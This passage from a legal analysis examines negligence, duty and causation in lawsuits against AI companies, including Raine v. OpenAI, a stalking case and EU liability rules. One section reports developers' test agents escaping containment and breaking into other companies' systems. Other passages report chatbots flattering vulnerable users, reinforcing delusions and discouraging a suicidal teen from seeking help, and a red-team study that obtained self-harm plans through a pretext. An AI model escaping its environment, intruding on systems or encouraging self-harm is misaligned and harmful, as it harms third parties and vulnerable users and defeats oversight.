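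Because of that distinction, the two estates could also fare differently on duty. Evidence that GPT-4o was dangerous for mentally ill users plainly supports a duty to Soelberg. The estate of his mother, Adams, needs evidence that OpenAI could foresee violence against others. In its favour, Adams was a single, identifiable person who lived with the user and allegedly featured in his delusions, unlike Chabba, who did not feature in the gunman's chats. Following *Weirum*, the estate can also argue that ChatGPT should not have reinforced the delusion, without having to argue that OpenAI should have telephoned her.

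The stalking case has the strongest evidence of knowledge. Jane Doe's former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write dozens of pseudo-clinical reports about her and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. Her complaint gives this sequence:

1. On 28 August 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and closed it. He appealed, and OpenAI upheld the decision that day.
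2. On 29 August OpenAI told him that it had closed the account by mistake and restored it.
3. In the days that followed he sent OpenAI's safety team frantic emails, one of which linked to a report on Doe under her full name.
4. On 13 November Doe wrote to OpenAI, named him as her stalker and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling", and she heard nothing more.
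5. Explicit threats followed, and in January 2026 the police arrested him. He was charged with four felonies, including communicating bomb threats.

A criminal court found the alleged stalker unfit to stand trial, then ordered his release in April because the state had failed to move him to a mental-health facility in time. Doe sued the next day. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked until 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI said it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with the reply Doe says she received in November, unless the situation it meant was his release.

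Kahn's order was temporary and did not establish a duty. It also required little of OpenAI, which had already suspended the man's account. But it shows that blocking one account is quick and feasible, so OpenAI will struggle to argue that protecting Doe would have been an unreasonable burden. The type of injury is a harder problem for Doe, because she alleges severe distress and damage to her reputation, and California recognises no general duty to avoid causing emotional distress through carelessness. She will have to base the duty on something else, such as OpenAI's reply to her report.

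| Person hurt | What OpenAI allegedly knew about the user | What it could have done | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chabba | What his chats contained | Stop helping, send the chats to a reviewer | Nobody had reported the user, and the victim was a stranger |
| Adams | What his chats contained, and that the model was risky for vulnerable users | Stop confirming the delusion | Knowledge of self-harm may not be knowledge of violence |
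| Doe | Its own flag, his emails and her written report | Keep the account closed | Her injury is mostly emotional |

### The privacy cost

A duty to find and report dangerous users would affect everyone else who uses the product. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot has a billion users and 100 of them discuss a real attack in a given year. Software flags 90 of the 100, along with one in every 100,000 of the rest, which is about 10,000 innocent people. Human reviewers read the flagged conversations and report 80 of the attackers and 500 of the innocent users to the police. Even with software this accurate, strangers would read the private conversations of about 10,000 innocent people, and the police would receive about six mistaken reports for every correct one.

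Some people would accept six needless police visits to prevent one shooting. But the innocent users in the example would include novelists and people with frightening thoughts they will never act on, and a police visit to someone in a mental-health crisis can go badly. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* predicted that patients who feared disclosure would stop confiding in therapists, which would make the public less safe. The same could happen with chatbots, though a user who stops confiding in a chatbot may lose less than a patient who gives up treatment.

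A duty to stop helping intrudes much less on privacy. The software already processes the conversation, and refusing to continue or closing the account need not involve telling anyone else what the user wrote. A duty to act on a credible report from a victim also requires no general surveillance. Doe's claim fits both duties. The widow's claim fits the first insofar as she says that ChatGPT should have refused to help, but her demand for an alert to the police raises the full privacy problem.

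Limiting the duty to what a company actually knew would give companies an incentive not to scan for dangerous users. OpenAI's flag is Doe's best evidence, and a company that never scanned would have produced no such evidence. Courts can reduce that incentive by asking what a careful company would have known, but then they have to decide how much scanning is reasonable.

### Agents that nobody told to do harm

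In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into other companies' systems. Mike Masnick explains in Techdirt's *Negligence stories* that some of Anthropic's prompts had told the models that everything around them was simulated, but because of a configuration error it was not.

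No user intended these intrusions, so the developer has no intervening criminal to blame. It started the agents, chose their task and built the test environment that failed to contain them. This looks like creating a risk, and a duty on that basis does not require a special relationship. OpenAI could argue that nobody can foresee every way out of a test environment, but courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. The July disclosures make that easy to prove for the next intrusion. Anthropic's configuration error is even closer to ordinary carelessness.

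A duty to these claimants is nevertheless the hardest to prove, because their loss is purely financial. American courts generally do not allow recovery in negligence for financial loss without injury to a person or damage to property. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a huge leak drove residents from their homes, and nearby businesses lost their customers. California's supreme court held that the businesses could not recover, because there was no sensible place to draw the line around such claims.

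Suppose an AI agent mistakenly disables a payroll company for a week. The company pays investigators, 300 client firms cannot pay their staff, and some of the staff miss their rent. The payroll company has the best claim against the developer, particularly if the agent destroyed something, though courts have disagreed about whether damaged data counts as damaged property. The client firms and the staff's landlords probably have no negligence claim.

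The main exception is a special relationship in which the defendant took on a task partly for the claimant's benefit. A California notary who botched a will had to compensate the woman who should have inherited. Jake Moffatt could recover a purely financial loss because he was Air Canada's customer. A company hacked by an AI agent that escaped from a test has normally had no dealings with the developer about that test.

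The federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, would avoid this obstacle because it lets some victims recover the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion. But its main provisions require someone to access a computer intentionally. Masnick reports a general consensus that OpenAI and Anthropic probably did not violate the Act, partly because no human decided to break in.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit ruled on a related question in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity's browser includes an assistant that shops on a user's behalf, and Amazon wanted to keep the assistant off its website. The judges held that the assistant, "however advanced", is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon. They expressly left open whether Perplexity could avoid tort liability for the assistant's actions (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit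 Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

The ruling gives AI companies only limited protection. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the judges as noting that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies partly on the user's direction. In a laboratory test, only people who work for the developer give directions, so if the software is just a tool, its user is the developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. In comments printed with McCarthy's article, Goldman adds that a provider may become the legally responsible actor itself if it facilitates its users' activities beyond some undefined point. After an accident, the intent requirement would still protect a developer from liability under the hacking statute, but not from liability for negligence, which requires no intent.

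### The school districts' defeat

In November 2026 a California appeals court applied a similar limit to social media. It refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts, in California, Florida, Rhode Island and Washington, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. Insurance Journal (2024) described the four as test plaintiffs whose claims were common to the broader litigation.

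The appeals court agreed with Judge Kuhl, who had dismissed the claims in June 2024. The school districts wanted to recover what they had spent on counselling, discipline and other responses to students' compulsive use of the apps. Kuhl reasoned that if they could recover these costs, then private schools, colleges, public health services and employers whose staff missed work years later could recover theirs too. One district cited a sink that a student had ripped from a bathroom wall. Kuhl held that such physical damage was either too remote from the design of an app or covered by Section 230.

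The federal court across the state, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, has been more receptive. Judge Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* let the school districts proceed with some of the claims they had brought under the laws of 19 states. In February 2026, she ruled that the platforms must face a Kentucky school system's negligence claim (MLex, *Social media companies fail to get judgment against school district*, 2026).

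If a school or hospital sues an AI company such as OpenAI over the cost of treating chatbot users, the company will probably cite the California ruling. The ruling is a much weaker defense against Chabba's widow, because Kuhl distinguished people whom a defendant's negligence injures directly from those who lose money because somebody else was hurt, and Chabba was shot. Kuhl also thought courts should not expand the common law to get around Section 230, but that reason is weaker when the company's own model generated the text.

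### What counts as reasonable care

Once a duty exists, the claimant has to show what a careful company would have done. Courts accept several kinds of evidence, and few of them are conclusive.

Internal warnings are often the most persuasive evidence. The Joshi complaint alleges that in 2024 people inside OpenAI warned that GPT-4o's new conversational style was sycophantic and manipulative, and that the company released it anyway. The claimant still has to match the warning to the injury, as Judge Seeborg's remark about Soelberg and Adams shows. In a shooting case, for example, a warning about sycophancy is weaker evidence than a warning about violence.

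A company's own rules can show what it thought necessary and feasible. Doe relies on OpenAI's usage policies, which banned harassment and the profiling of individuals. OpenAI can answer that those policies govern users' conduct and are not a promise to catch every offender. Doe's stronger evidence concerns the model's instructions. She alleges that OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required the model to refuse harmful requests and reject false premises, but that by 2025 a newer version required it to "never change or quit the conversation". If that is right, OpenAI cannot easily argue that the stricter design was impossible, because the company had already used it.

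Written procedures can matter a great deal. In *E.I. v. El Segundo Unified School District* (2025), staff failed to follow the district's own plans for dealing with bullying, and a California appeals court upheld a verdict of about $1 million for the student. AALRR's *California Court Finds School District Liable for Failure to Protect Student* (2025) says the court linked the duty to protect pupils to the duty to follow those policies. However, schools have a special relationship with their pupils, and the plans mattered partly because they defeated an immunity that only public bodies have (LCW's *Court upholds 1 million verdict against school district*). A private company's policy is normally just evidence for the jury to weigh.

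A developer that follows industry practice looks reasonable, but a court can still find it liable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although few tugs carried them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a precaution. AI companies have been selling chatbots for only a few years, so their customs deserve less deference than those of an old trade.

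In California, a jury may presume carelessness if the defendant broke a safety law and caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect. SB 243, a state law that took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. It could help the family of such a user, but it does not address harm to a stranger whom the user attacks.

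### Will safety promises be used against those who make them?

Many AI companies publish safety frameworks listing the dangers they test for and the safeguards they will apply. A lawyer can compare a company's framework with what the company did, but can't make that comparison for a rival that published nothing. The Joshi suit goes further and uses OpenAI's founding mission as evidence of negligence, arguing that the non-profit was created on the premise that its models needed strong safeguards (CyberScoop). If judges gave much weight to documents like these, companies would have good reason to write vaguer ones.

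Promising more than ordinary care creates a real but limited legal risk for a company. A company that falls short of such a promise has not necessarily been careless, and a judge can tell the jury so. Under the undertaking theory, the claimant must also show that the promise increased the danger or that somebody relied on it, which rules out most mission statements. Having no written plan is also risky, because the company then has little to show a jury that asks what it did about a known danger. The largest developers cannot stop publishing anyway, because another California law, SB 53, has required them to publish a framework since January 2026.

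Specific promises deserve more weight than general ones. When OpenAI told Doe that it would take "appropriate action", she could reasonably have expected it to review the account, and she may have delayed other steps while she waited. Holding the company to that answer would not punish it for having a safety policy. A voluntary disclosure such as Anthropic's is a harder case. Anthropic searched its old tests after OpenAI's incident and reported what it found, and any company whose systems it entered can now use that report in court. The rule that keeps later safety improvements out of evidence in many negligence cases generally does not cover an investigation into what went wrong, so a developer that looks for past accidents takes a legal risk it could avoid by not looking.

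## Proving that the output caused the harm

A company can owe a duty of care, break it and still win, because the claimant must also show that the breach made a difference. When the bottle exploded in Gladys Escola's hand, nobody made a decision between the defect and the injury. In most chatbot cases somebody did, so the claimant has to prove a chain with three links:

1. The company's design or carelessness made the harmful output more likely than it would otherwise have been.
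2. The output changed what a person did.
3. The law treats that person's act as the company's responsibility.

The first two links are matters of fact, and the third is the policy limit that lawyers call proximate causation. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* predicts that causation will probably decide the pending negligence and wrongful-death claims.

### But-for causes and substantial factors

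Courts usually start by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, which is called the but-for test. The result depends on what the claimant says the company did wrong. OpenAI says the Florida State University gunman got only publicly available information from ChatGPT. That is a strong defense if the complaint is that ChatGPT supplied facts, because he could have found them with a search engine, but it is weak if the complaint is that ChatGPT encouraged him or helped him turn the facts into a plan.

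The but-for test gives an absurd result when two causes are each enough on their own. If two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have burned down, neither is a but-for cause. California juries therefore ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm, as K.G.M.'s jury did. This is usually no easier to prove, because the state's supreme court held in *Viner v. Sweet* (2003) that the substantial-factor test generally includes the but-for test, with an exception mainly for cases like the two fires.

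Under either test, it is enough for a bereaved family to prove that this death, at this time, would probably not have happened without the output. The family does not have to prove that the person would never have died by suicide.

### When a suicide or a crime breaks the chain

American courts traditionally treated suicide as the dead person's own decision, so they did not consider anyone's earlier negligence its legal cause. *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals decision, made the rule depend on the defendant's state of mind. If the defendant was negligent, the suicide still counts as the person's own decision unless the negligence produced an impulse the person could not control. If the defendant meant to cause serious mental distress, the family needs to show only that the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

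Families get more help from the principle that an act does not break the chain of causation if the danger of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (2000), the House of Lords held the London police liable for the suicide of a prisoner they knew to be at risk, though it halved the damages because the prisoner shared responsibility. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), it held an employer liable for the suicide of a man who had become severely depressed after an accident at work six years earlier. An AI company that trains its chatbot to respond to suicidal users has foreseen that some users will be suicidal, so it cannot easily call a suicide unforeseeable.

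A user's crime can also break the chain of causation, and a planned attack on strangers is more likely to do so than a killing that grew out of a delusion the chatbot had reinforced. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg pleads that he would not have killed his mother without ChatGPT, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The estate is alleging but-for causation. It must also persuade a court that OpenAI should be held liable for what he did.

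A user's own carelessness normally reduces the damages without ending the claim. California juries divide responsibility by percentage and can assign some of it to people who were not sued. For losses that are not financial, such as the loss of a child's companionship, each defendant generally pays only its own percentage. If a jury valued that loss at $10 million and found the AI company 40% responsible, the company would owe $4 million.

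### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August.

Their *Complaint* (2025) connects the design to the output through GPT-4o's memory, human mannerisms and flattery, which they say OpenAI built to keep users talking. They also blame contradictory instructions. OpenAI's rules required the model to refuse requests about self-harm, but also to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they meant. ChatGPT refused to reproduce copyrighted books, yet OpenAI's instructions for conversations about suicide required it only to "take extra care".

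The parents rely on the conversations to connect the output to Adam's conduct. They say that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, gave him information about methods and offered to help him write a note. By their count, it mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did. Their most important allegation may be that when Adam wrote that he wanted to leave something where his family would find it, so that someone would try to stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to. If a jury accepts that account, it can identify a moment when a different reply might have brought help.

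Claims Journal (2025) quotes OpenAI's answer, filed on 25 November 2025, as saying that a full reading of the chats shows that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI made several points:

- Adam had told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.
- ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.
- He said he had repeatedly asked people for help and that they had ignored him.
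- He had broken the terms of use.

*OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that, in its filing, OpenAI also blamed Adam's "failure to heed warnings" and other people's failure to respond to his distress, and said he had tried to get round the safeguards. The parents' lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

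The parents cannot dispute that Adam had earlier suicidal thoughts, because their own complaint quotes him as saying that they began when he was about 11. Those thoughts make it only slightly more plausible that he would have died anyway. About 12.8 million American adults seriously considered suicide in 2023, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and about 49,000 people of all ages died by it. Adam's actions shortly before his death are better evidence for OpenAI. The parents say that he had already attempted suicide in March, when he was using ChatGPT for nearly four hours a day. OpenAI will try to explain that attempt as a sign of a worsening illness, and the parents will try to explain it as a sign of the product's effect on him.

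The 100 referrals weaken the argument that ChatGPT should have suggested a crisis line more often, because OpenAI could reply that Adam had ignored such suggestions many times. That reply does not work against the argument that ChatGPT should have ended the conversation or alerted his parents, because nobody had tried either. Redirecting users may be the better design for the public as a whole, but the parents have a stronger causal argument about the safeguards that OpenAI did not use. The referrals also suggest that the software detected the danger, which helps the parents argue that the harm was foreseeable.

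OpenAI's argument that Adam breached its terms of use is probably its weakest on causation. A breach breaks the chain of causation only if the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, and OpenAI knew that teenagers talked to ChatGPT about their problems. Jurors could still consider Adam's attempts to evade the safeguards when they divide responsibility.

In October 2025 the parents amended their complaint to allege intentional misconduct. They said OpenAI had relaxed its rules on suicide that February, and that Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to about 300 a day in April, while the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%. The timing fits their theory, but his illness could also have been getting worse for other reasons. The allegation of intent could help them under *Tate*, though a company can intend to keep users talking without intending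 to distress them.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on causation in *Raine*. Judge Ethan Schulman runs the coordinated ChatGPT cases, and in August he appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the claimants, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The number of suits had reached 33 by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

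One of the newest suits may offer better evidence on timing. Charbel Habib says that his 15-year-old son, Mathias, first expressed suicidal thoughts in late March 2026, after ChatGPT had introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted. Mathias died in April. If the records show no earlier signs, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that he would have died anyway.

### Logs, model versions and expert witnesses

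| Link | What the claimant needs | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Design to output | The model's instructions, tests of long conversations, and replays with a safeguard added | Replays in which the safeguard made little difference, or proof that the user evaded it |
| Output to conduct | Messages showing a change of mind after a reply, testimony from family and friends, a psychiatrist's opinion | Medical records, earlier writings, evidence of other pressures |
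| Conduct to liability | Internal warnings and flags showing that the company foresaw such an act | Proof of an independent decision that nobody could have predicted |

Chat logs are the most valuable evidence in nearly every case. They show what the user read and wrote, in order, but not what the user was doing or feeling away from the screen. Short extracts can also mislead. OpenAI complained in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the Raines had quoted the chats selectively, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. By mid-December the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

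Hearsay rules, which limit the use of out-of-court statements as proof of what they assert, cause few problems here. A family offers ChatGPT's replies to show what the user read, not that the replies were true. California also lets a defendant in a wrongful-death suit use the dead person's statements against the family, so OpenAI can rely on what Adam wrote about his past.

Other people's logs are harder to get. A claimant who wants to compare how users in crisis fared with and without a safeguard needs thousands of other users' conversations. When newspapers suing for copyright infringement obtained an order for 20 million ChatGPT logs, OpenAI (2025) objected that this would be "one of the largest transfers of private personal information" a federal court had ever ordered. In January 2026, a judge upheld the order, which covered logs with identifying details removed. Conversations about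 suicide are more sensitive than most, so a court might allow a smaller sample or let only the experts see the logs.

The claimant also has to match the evidence to the version of the model that the user talked to. For example, the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew came out on 25 April 2025, two weeks after Adam Raine died, so it can at most support an argument that earlier versions had a milder form of the same fault. An expert also needs the system instructions (hidden text that the company puts before a conversation), the stored memories about the user, and the settings of any separate software that screened the messages.

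National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) expects claimants to seek internal safety evaluations, model cards and records of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. The Raines already have safety test results from a document OpenAI published with GPT-5. On instructions for self-harm, GPT-4o scored 100% when testers sent it one prompt at a time, but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. This is good evidence that longer conversations weakened the safeguards, but it does not give the failure rate in Adam's conversations, which were far longer than a normal test. OpenAI announced in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it had begun using tests that simulate extended mental-health conversations, and an expert could ask to run them on GPT-4o.

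Judges decide whether jurors may hear an expert. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the side calling the expert must show that the opinion probably rests on enough facts and on a reliable method, reliably applied to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, what its error rate is, and whether experts in the field generally accept it. California judges apply a similar check under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012).

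In a suicide case, the family will probably call a psychiatrist who has reconstructed the person's last months from records and interviews, a method called a psychological autopsy. Researchers have used it for decades, but the people interviewed are grieving and already know that the death was a suicide. The company will call its own psychiatrist to point to other causes. The social media companies are doing something similar in the next California trials, where the two sides disagree about whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the claimants' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Such evidence may be relevant to causation, but it may also make jurors dislike a family for reasons unrelated to the product.

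### What research shows about groups of users

Research from 2025 and 2026 has focused more on what chatbots write than on what users then do. In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, each 100 times. Thirteen clinicians had graded the questions by risk. None of the chatbots directly answered any question in the highest-risk group, but they did not reliably distinguish between the intermediate risk levels. Each of the 9,000 answers was a reply to a single question, so the study could not detect safeguards that fail after hours of conversation.

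Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds in chats with ChatGPT. It usually gave warnings, but supplied detailed plans for self-injury or drug use once they said the information was for a presentation (Fortune, 2025). The group classified 53% of 1,200 responses as harmful. The researchers were trying to get harmful answers, so the figure does not estimate how often ordinary teenagers see them.

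There is some experimental evidence that a model's output can change people's attitudes. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants. People who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more certain that they were right and less willing to make peace than people who used a less flattering one. Participants were assigned at random, so the model probably caused the difference. But the experiments only measured intentions after a short exchange, and they concerned personal conflicts, which are very different from delusions.

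*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week study of 981 people. Participants who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the subject of conversation, but not how long people used it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. A defence lawyer would make that argument about a user like Adam.

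The most direct evidence about patients comes from a Danish study, *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness* (Olsen et al., 2026). It searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose notes suggested that chatbot use had harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. Clinicians had not systematically asked about chatbots, so the true number could be much higher. But the study had no comparison group, and some of the delusions would have worsened anyway.

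A chatbot with many users will also have many who come to harm for unrelated reasons. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. At the world's average suicide rate, about 9 per 100,000 a year, roughly 80,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. A death after months of intimate conversation with a chatbot is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the chatbot caused it.

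Even a perfect study of a group could not prove that a chatbot harmed a particular person. If chatbots raised a risk by 20% in a large group, that average might include people they helped, many they did not affect and a few they harmed severely. Group data can show that a product can cause an injury, which lawyers call general causation. The claimant still needs logs, medical history and witnesses to prove that the product injured this person, which is called specific causation.

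### Replaying a conversation

If the model still exists, a claimant can test whether its design contributed to the harmful reply. In an example with invented figures, an expert gives the model the real conversation up to the harmful reply, then has it answer 200 times without the safeguard that the claimant says was missing and 200 times with it. The answers vary because models choose their words partly at random. The model gives 120 harmful replies without the safeguard and 30 with it.

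The risk of a harmful reply is 60% without the safeguard and 15% with it, a risk ratio of 4. At most 30 of the 120 harmful replies would have happened anyway, so the safeguard would have prevented at least 90 of them, or 75%. The general formula is (*R* − 1)/*R*, where *R* is the risk ratio. If the replays match the original conditions, and the safeguard never makes a harmless reply harmful, there is a 75% chance that its absence explains the reply the user received.

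The reply must also have changed what the user did. Suppose the psychiatric evidence puts the chance that it did at 60%, given that the reply was harmful and that a safeguard would have prevented it. The chance that both links hold is then 0.75 × 0.60, or 45%, which is below the civil standard of more likely than not. With 200 runs of each kind, the 95% range for the 75% figure is about 65% to 82%, and even the top of that range gives a joint chance of 49%, which is still below the standard.

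The claimant could win with better evidence about the user, since anything above 67% on that link would be enough. The claimant could also win by showing that a safer alternative design produced fewer than 20 harmful replies in 200, which would raise the joint chance above 50% without any new evidence about the user.

Courts accept the first half of this reasoning in some drug and chemical cases. When *Daubert* returned to the Ninth Circuit in 1995, the judges wanted studies showing that an anti-nausea drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects, because the drug would only then be the probable cause of a particular child's injury. Other courts treat a doubled risk as helpful but not essential.

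Judges are much less willing to let lawyers multiply probabilities. In *People v. Collins* (1968), California's supreme court overturned a robbery conviction because the prosecutor had multiplied made-up odds for features such as a yellow car and a man with a beard, without showing that the features were independent. A court should likewise reject the invented 60% above if a lawyer asked a jury to accept it. But an expert could present the replay results and let the jurors weigh them with the other evidence.

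The form of the jury's verdict could then change the outcome. Jurors who decided the two links separately would find each more likely than not, and the claimant would win. If the judge asked only whether the missing safeguard was a substantial factor in the death, jurors who reasoned consistently would put the probability at 45%, and the claimant would lose. The single question is more accurate and is also the usual form in California.

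Some states soften the all-or-nothing result in medical cases. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), Massachusetts's highest court let a patient's family recover for the reduced chance of survival that a doctor's negligence had caused. Under that approach, a plaintiff who showed a 45% probability of causation might recover 45% of full damages, but courts have mostly confined it to medicine.

### Retired and altered models

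A replay keeps the user's messages fixed. If ChatGPT had responded differently in December 2024, Adam Raine would have written different messages in January, and nobody can know what they would have been. Replays therefore work best when the plaintiff blames a single decisive reply late in a conversation, and worst when the plaintiff claims that months of flattery changed someone.

Testing whether an output caused the harm requires the model that produced it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so outside experts can no longer test the product as Adam Raine used it. Testing a newer model shows only how that model behaves, and courts generally exclude experiments whose conditions differ too much from the original. A claimant's lawyer should therefore ask early for an order preserving the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the system instructions, the screening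 software and the user's stored memories. A company that expects to be sued already has a duty to keep relevant evidence. If it destroys that evidence, a judge can punish the company and may let the jury assume that the evidence was unfavourable.

An older California precedent, *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), could help claimants more. A father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard and no sign warning of this, and nobody saw what happened. The state's supreme court required the motel to prove that its violation had not caused the deaths, because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. A claimant could argue that an AI company creates the same gap in the evidence if it fails to install a required safeguard and then discards the model. The analogy is imperfect, since a chatbot leaves a written record and the motel had broken a specific safety statute.

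### Disclosure and presumptions in European law

The European Union's new product liability directive, which expressly covers software, makes such shifts part of the ordinary rules. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets. This is a larger change in many European countries than it would be in America, where parties already exchange evidence extensively.

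Article 10 adds presumptions, all of which the defendant can rebut:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as ordered | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use | A defect |
| The product was defective, and this damage is typical of such a defect | Causation |
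| Proof is excessively difficult for technical or scientific reasons, and a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever of the two is difficult to prove, or both |

The rule about typical damage suits a burst battery better than a suicide, which usually has several causes. The last rule is more promising for the family of a chatbot user. According to the directive's preamble, a claimant in an AI case does not have to explain the system's characteristics or how they make causation harder to prove. But the claimant must still show that the causal link is "likely". If national courts read that as more than 50%, the 45% in the invented example would be too low in Europe too. The rule would help most in countries such as Germany, where a judge must normally be convinced of a fact, not just think it probable.

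The directive would also defeat one of OpenAI's arguments in *Raine*. Under Article 13, a company's liability to the victim is not reduced when a third party's act or omission contributed to the damage. Friends' failure to notice the warning signs would therefore not reduce the award, although the victim's own fault could.

A second European proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, dealt directly with the design link in claims based on fault. If a claimant proved a relevant breach of duty, and the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI system's output, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage. In the invented example, a company that could not rebut the presumption would have lost, because the claimant would have needed to prove only the 60% link.

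The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Injured people can still use the product liability directive. The directive does not compensate businesses, so if an escaped AI agent damages a company's systems, the company has to prove fault and causation under national law.

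## Getting a ruling that binds other courts

Claimants have won several rulings against AI companies, but almost all came from trial judges, whose rulings don't bind other judges. California is particularly strict about this. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a San Diego Superior Court judge refused to take judicial notice of a document, quoting the state's rule that a written trial court ruling "has no precedential value". The closest thing to appellate authority on AI harm is the Ninth Circuit's August 2026 decision in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which concerned hacking law and did not decide tort liability.

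A strong case may make a better ruling less likely, because the defendant has more reason to settle.

### How settlement removes the strong cases

Suppose 100 claims raise the same legal question. Courts would rule for the claimant in 70% of the 50 claims with good facts and 20% of the 50 with poor facts. If every claim went to a ruling, claimants would win 45. Now suppose the company settles 40 of the good claims. Claimants would win seven of the ten good claims that remain and ten of the poor ones, which is 17 of 60 rulings, or 28%. A judge who reads only the decided cases will think the legal theory is much weaker than it is. The same effect occurs whenever a repeat player can tell good claims from bad ones and settles the good ones.

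*Garcia v. Character Technologies* shows how a promising case can end this way. After Judge Conway let most of the claims proceed in May 2025, the defendants asked her for permission to appeal immediately. A federal trial judge can grant it only if the order turns on a controlling question of law, the answer is open to substantial disagreement, and an immediate appeal may end the case sooner. Conway refused in July. Her order would have been awkward to review because it had left open whether the model's output was speech.

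The defendants then faced discovery and a trial over a 14-year-old's death before any appeals court would hear them. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google settled with Garcia and with families who had sued in Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms. The settlement left Conway's order in place, and lawyers still cite it, but the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, will never review it.

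The defamation cases fit the pattern less well. Meta settled with Robby Starbuck within about four months, before any ruling. OpenAI fought Mark Walters's suit, in which the only person who read the accusation had not believed it, and won. But Google fought Starbuck's suit even though he had complained to the company repeatedly, and it lost its motion to dismiss. Meta may also have had political reasons to settle with a conservative activist, so its settlement is not good evidence that it feared a precedent.

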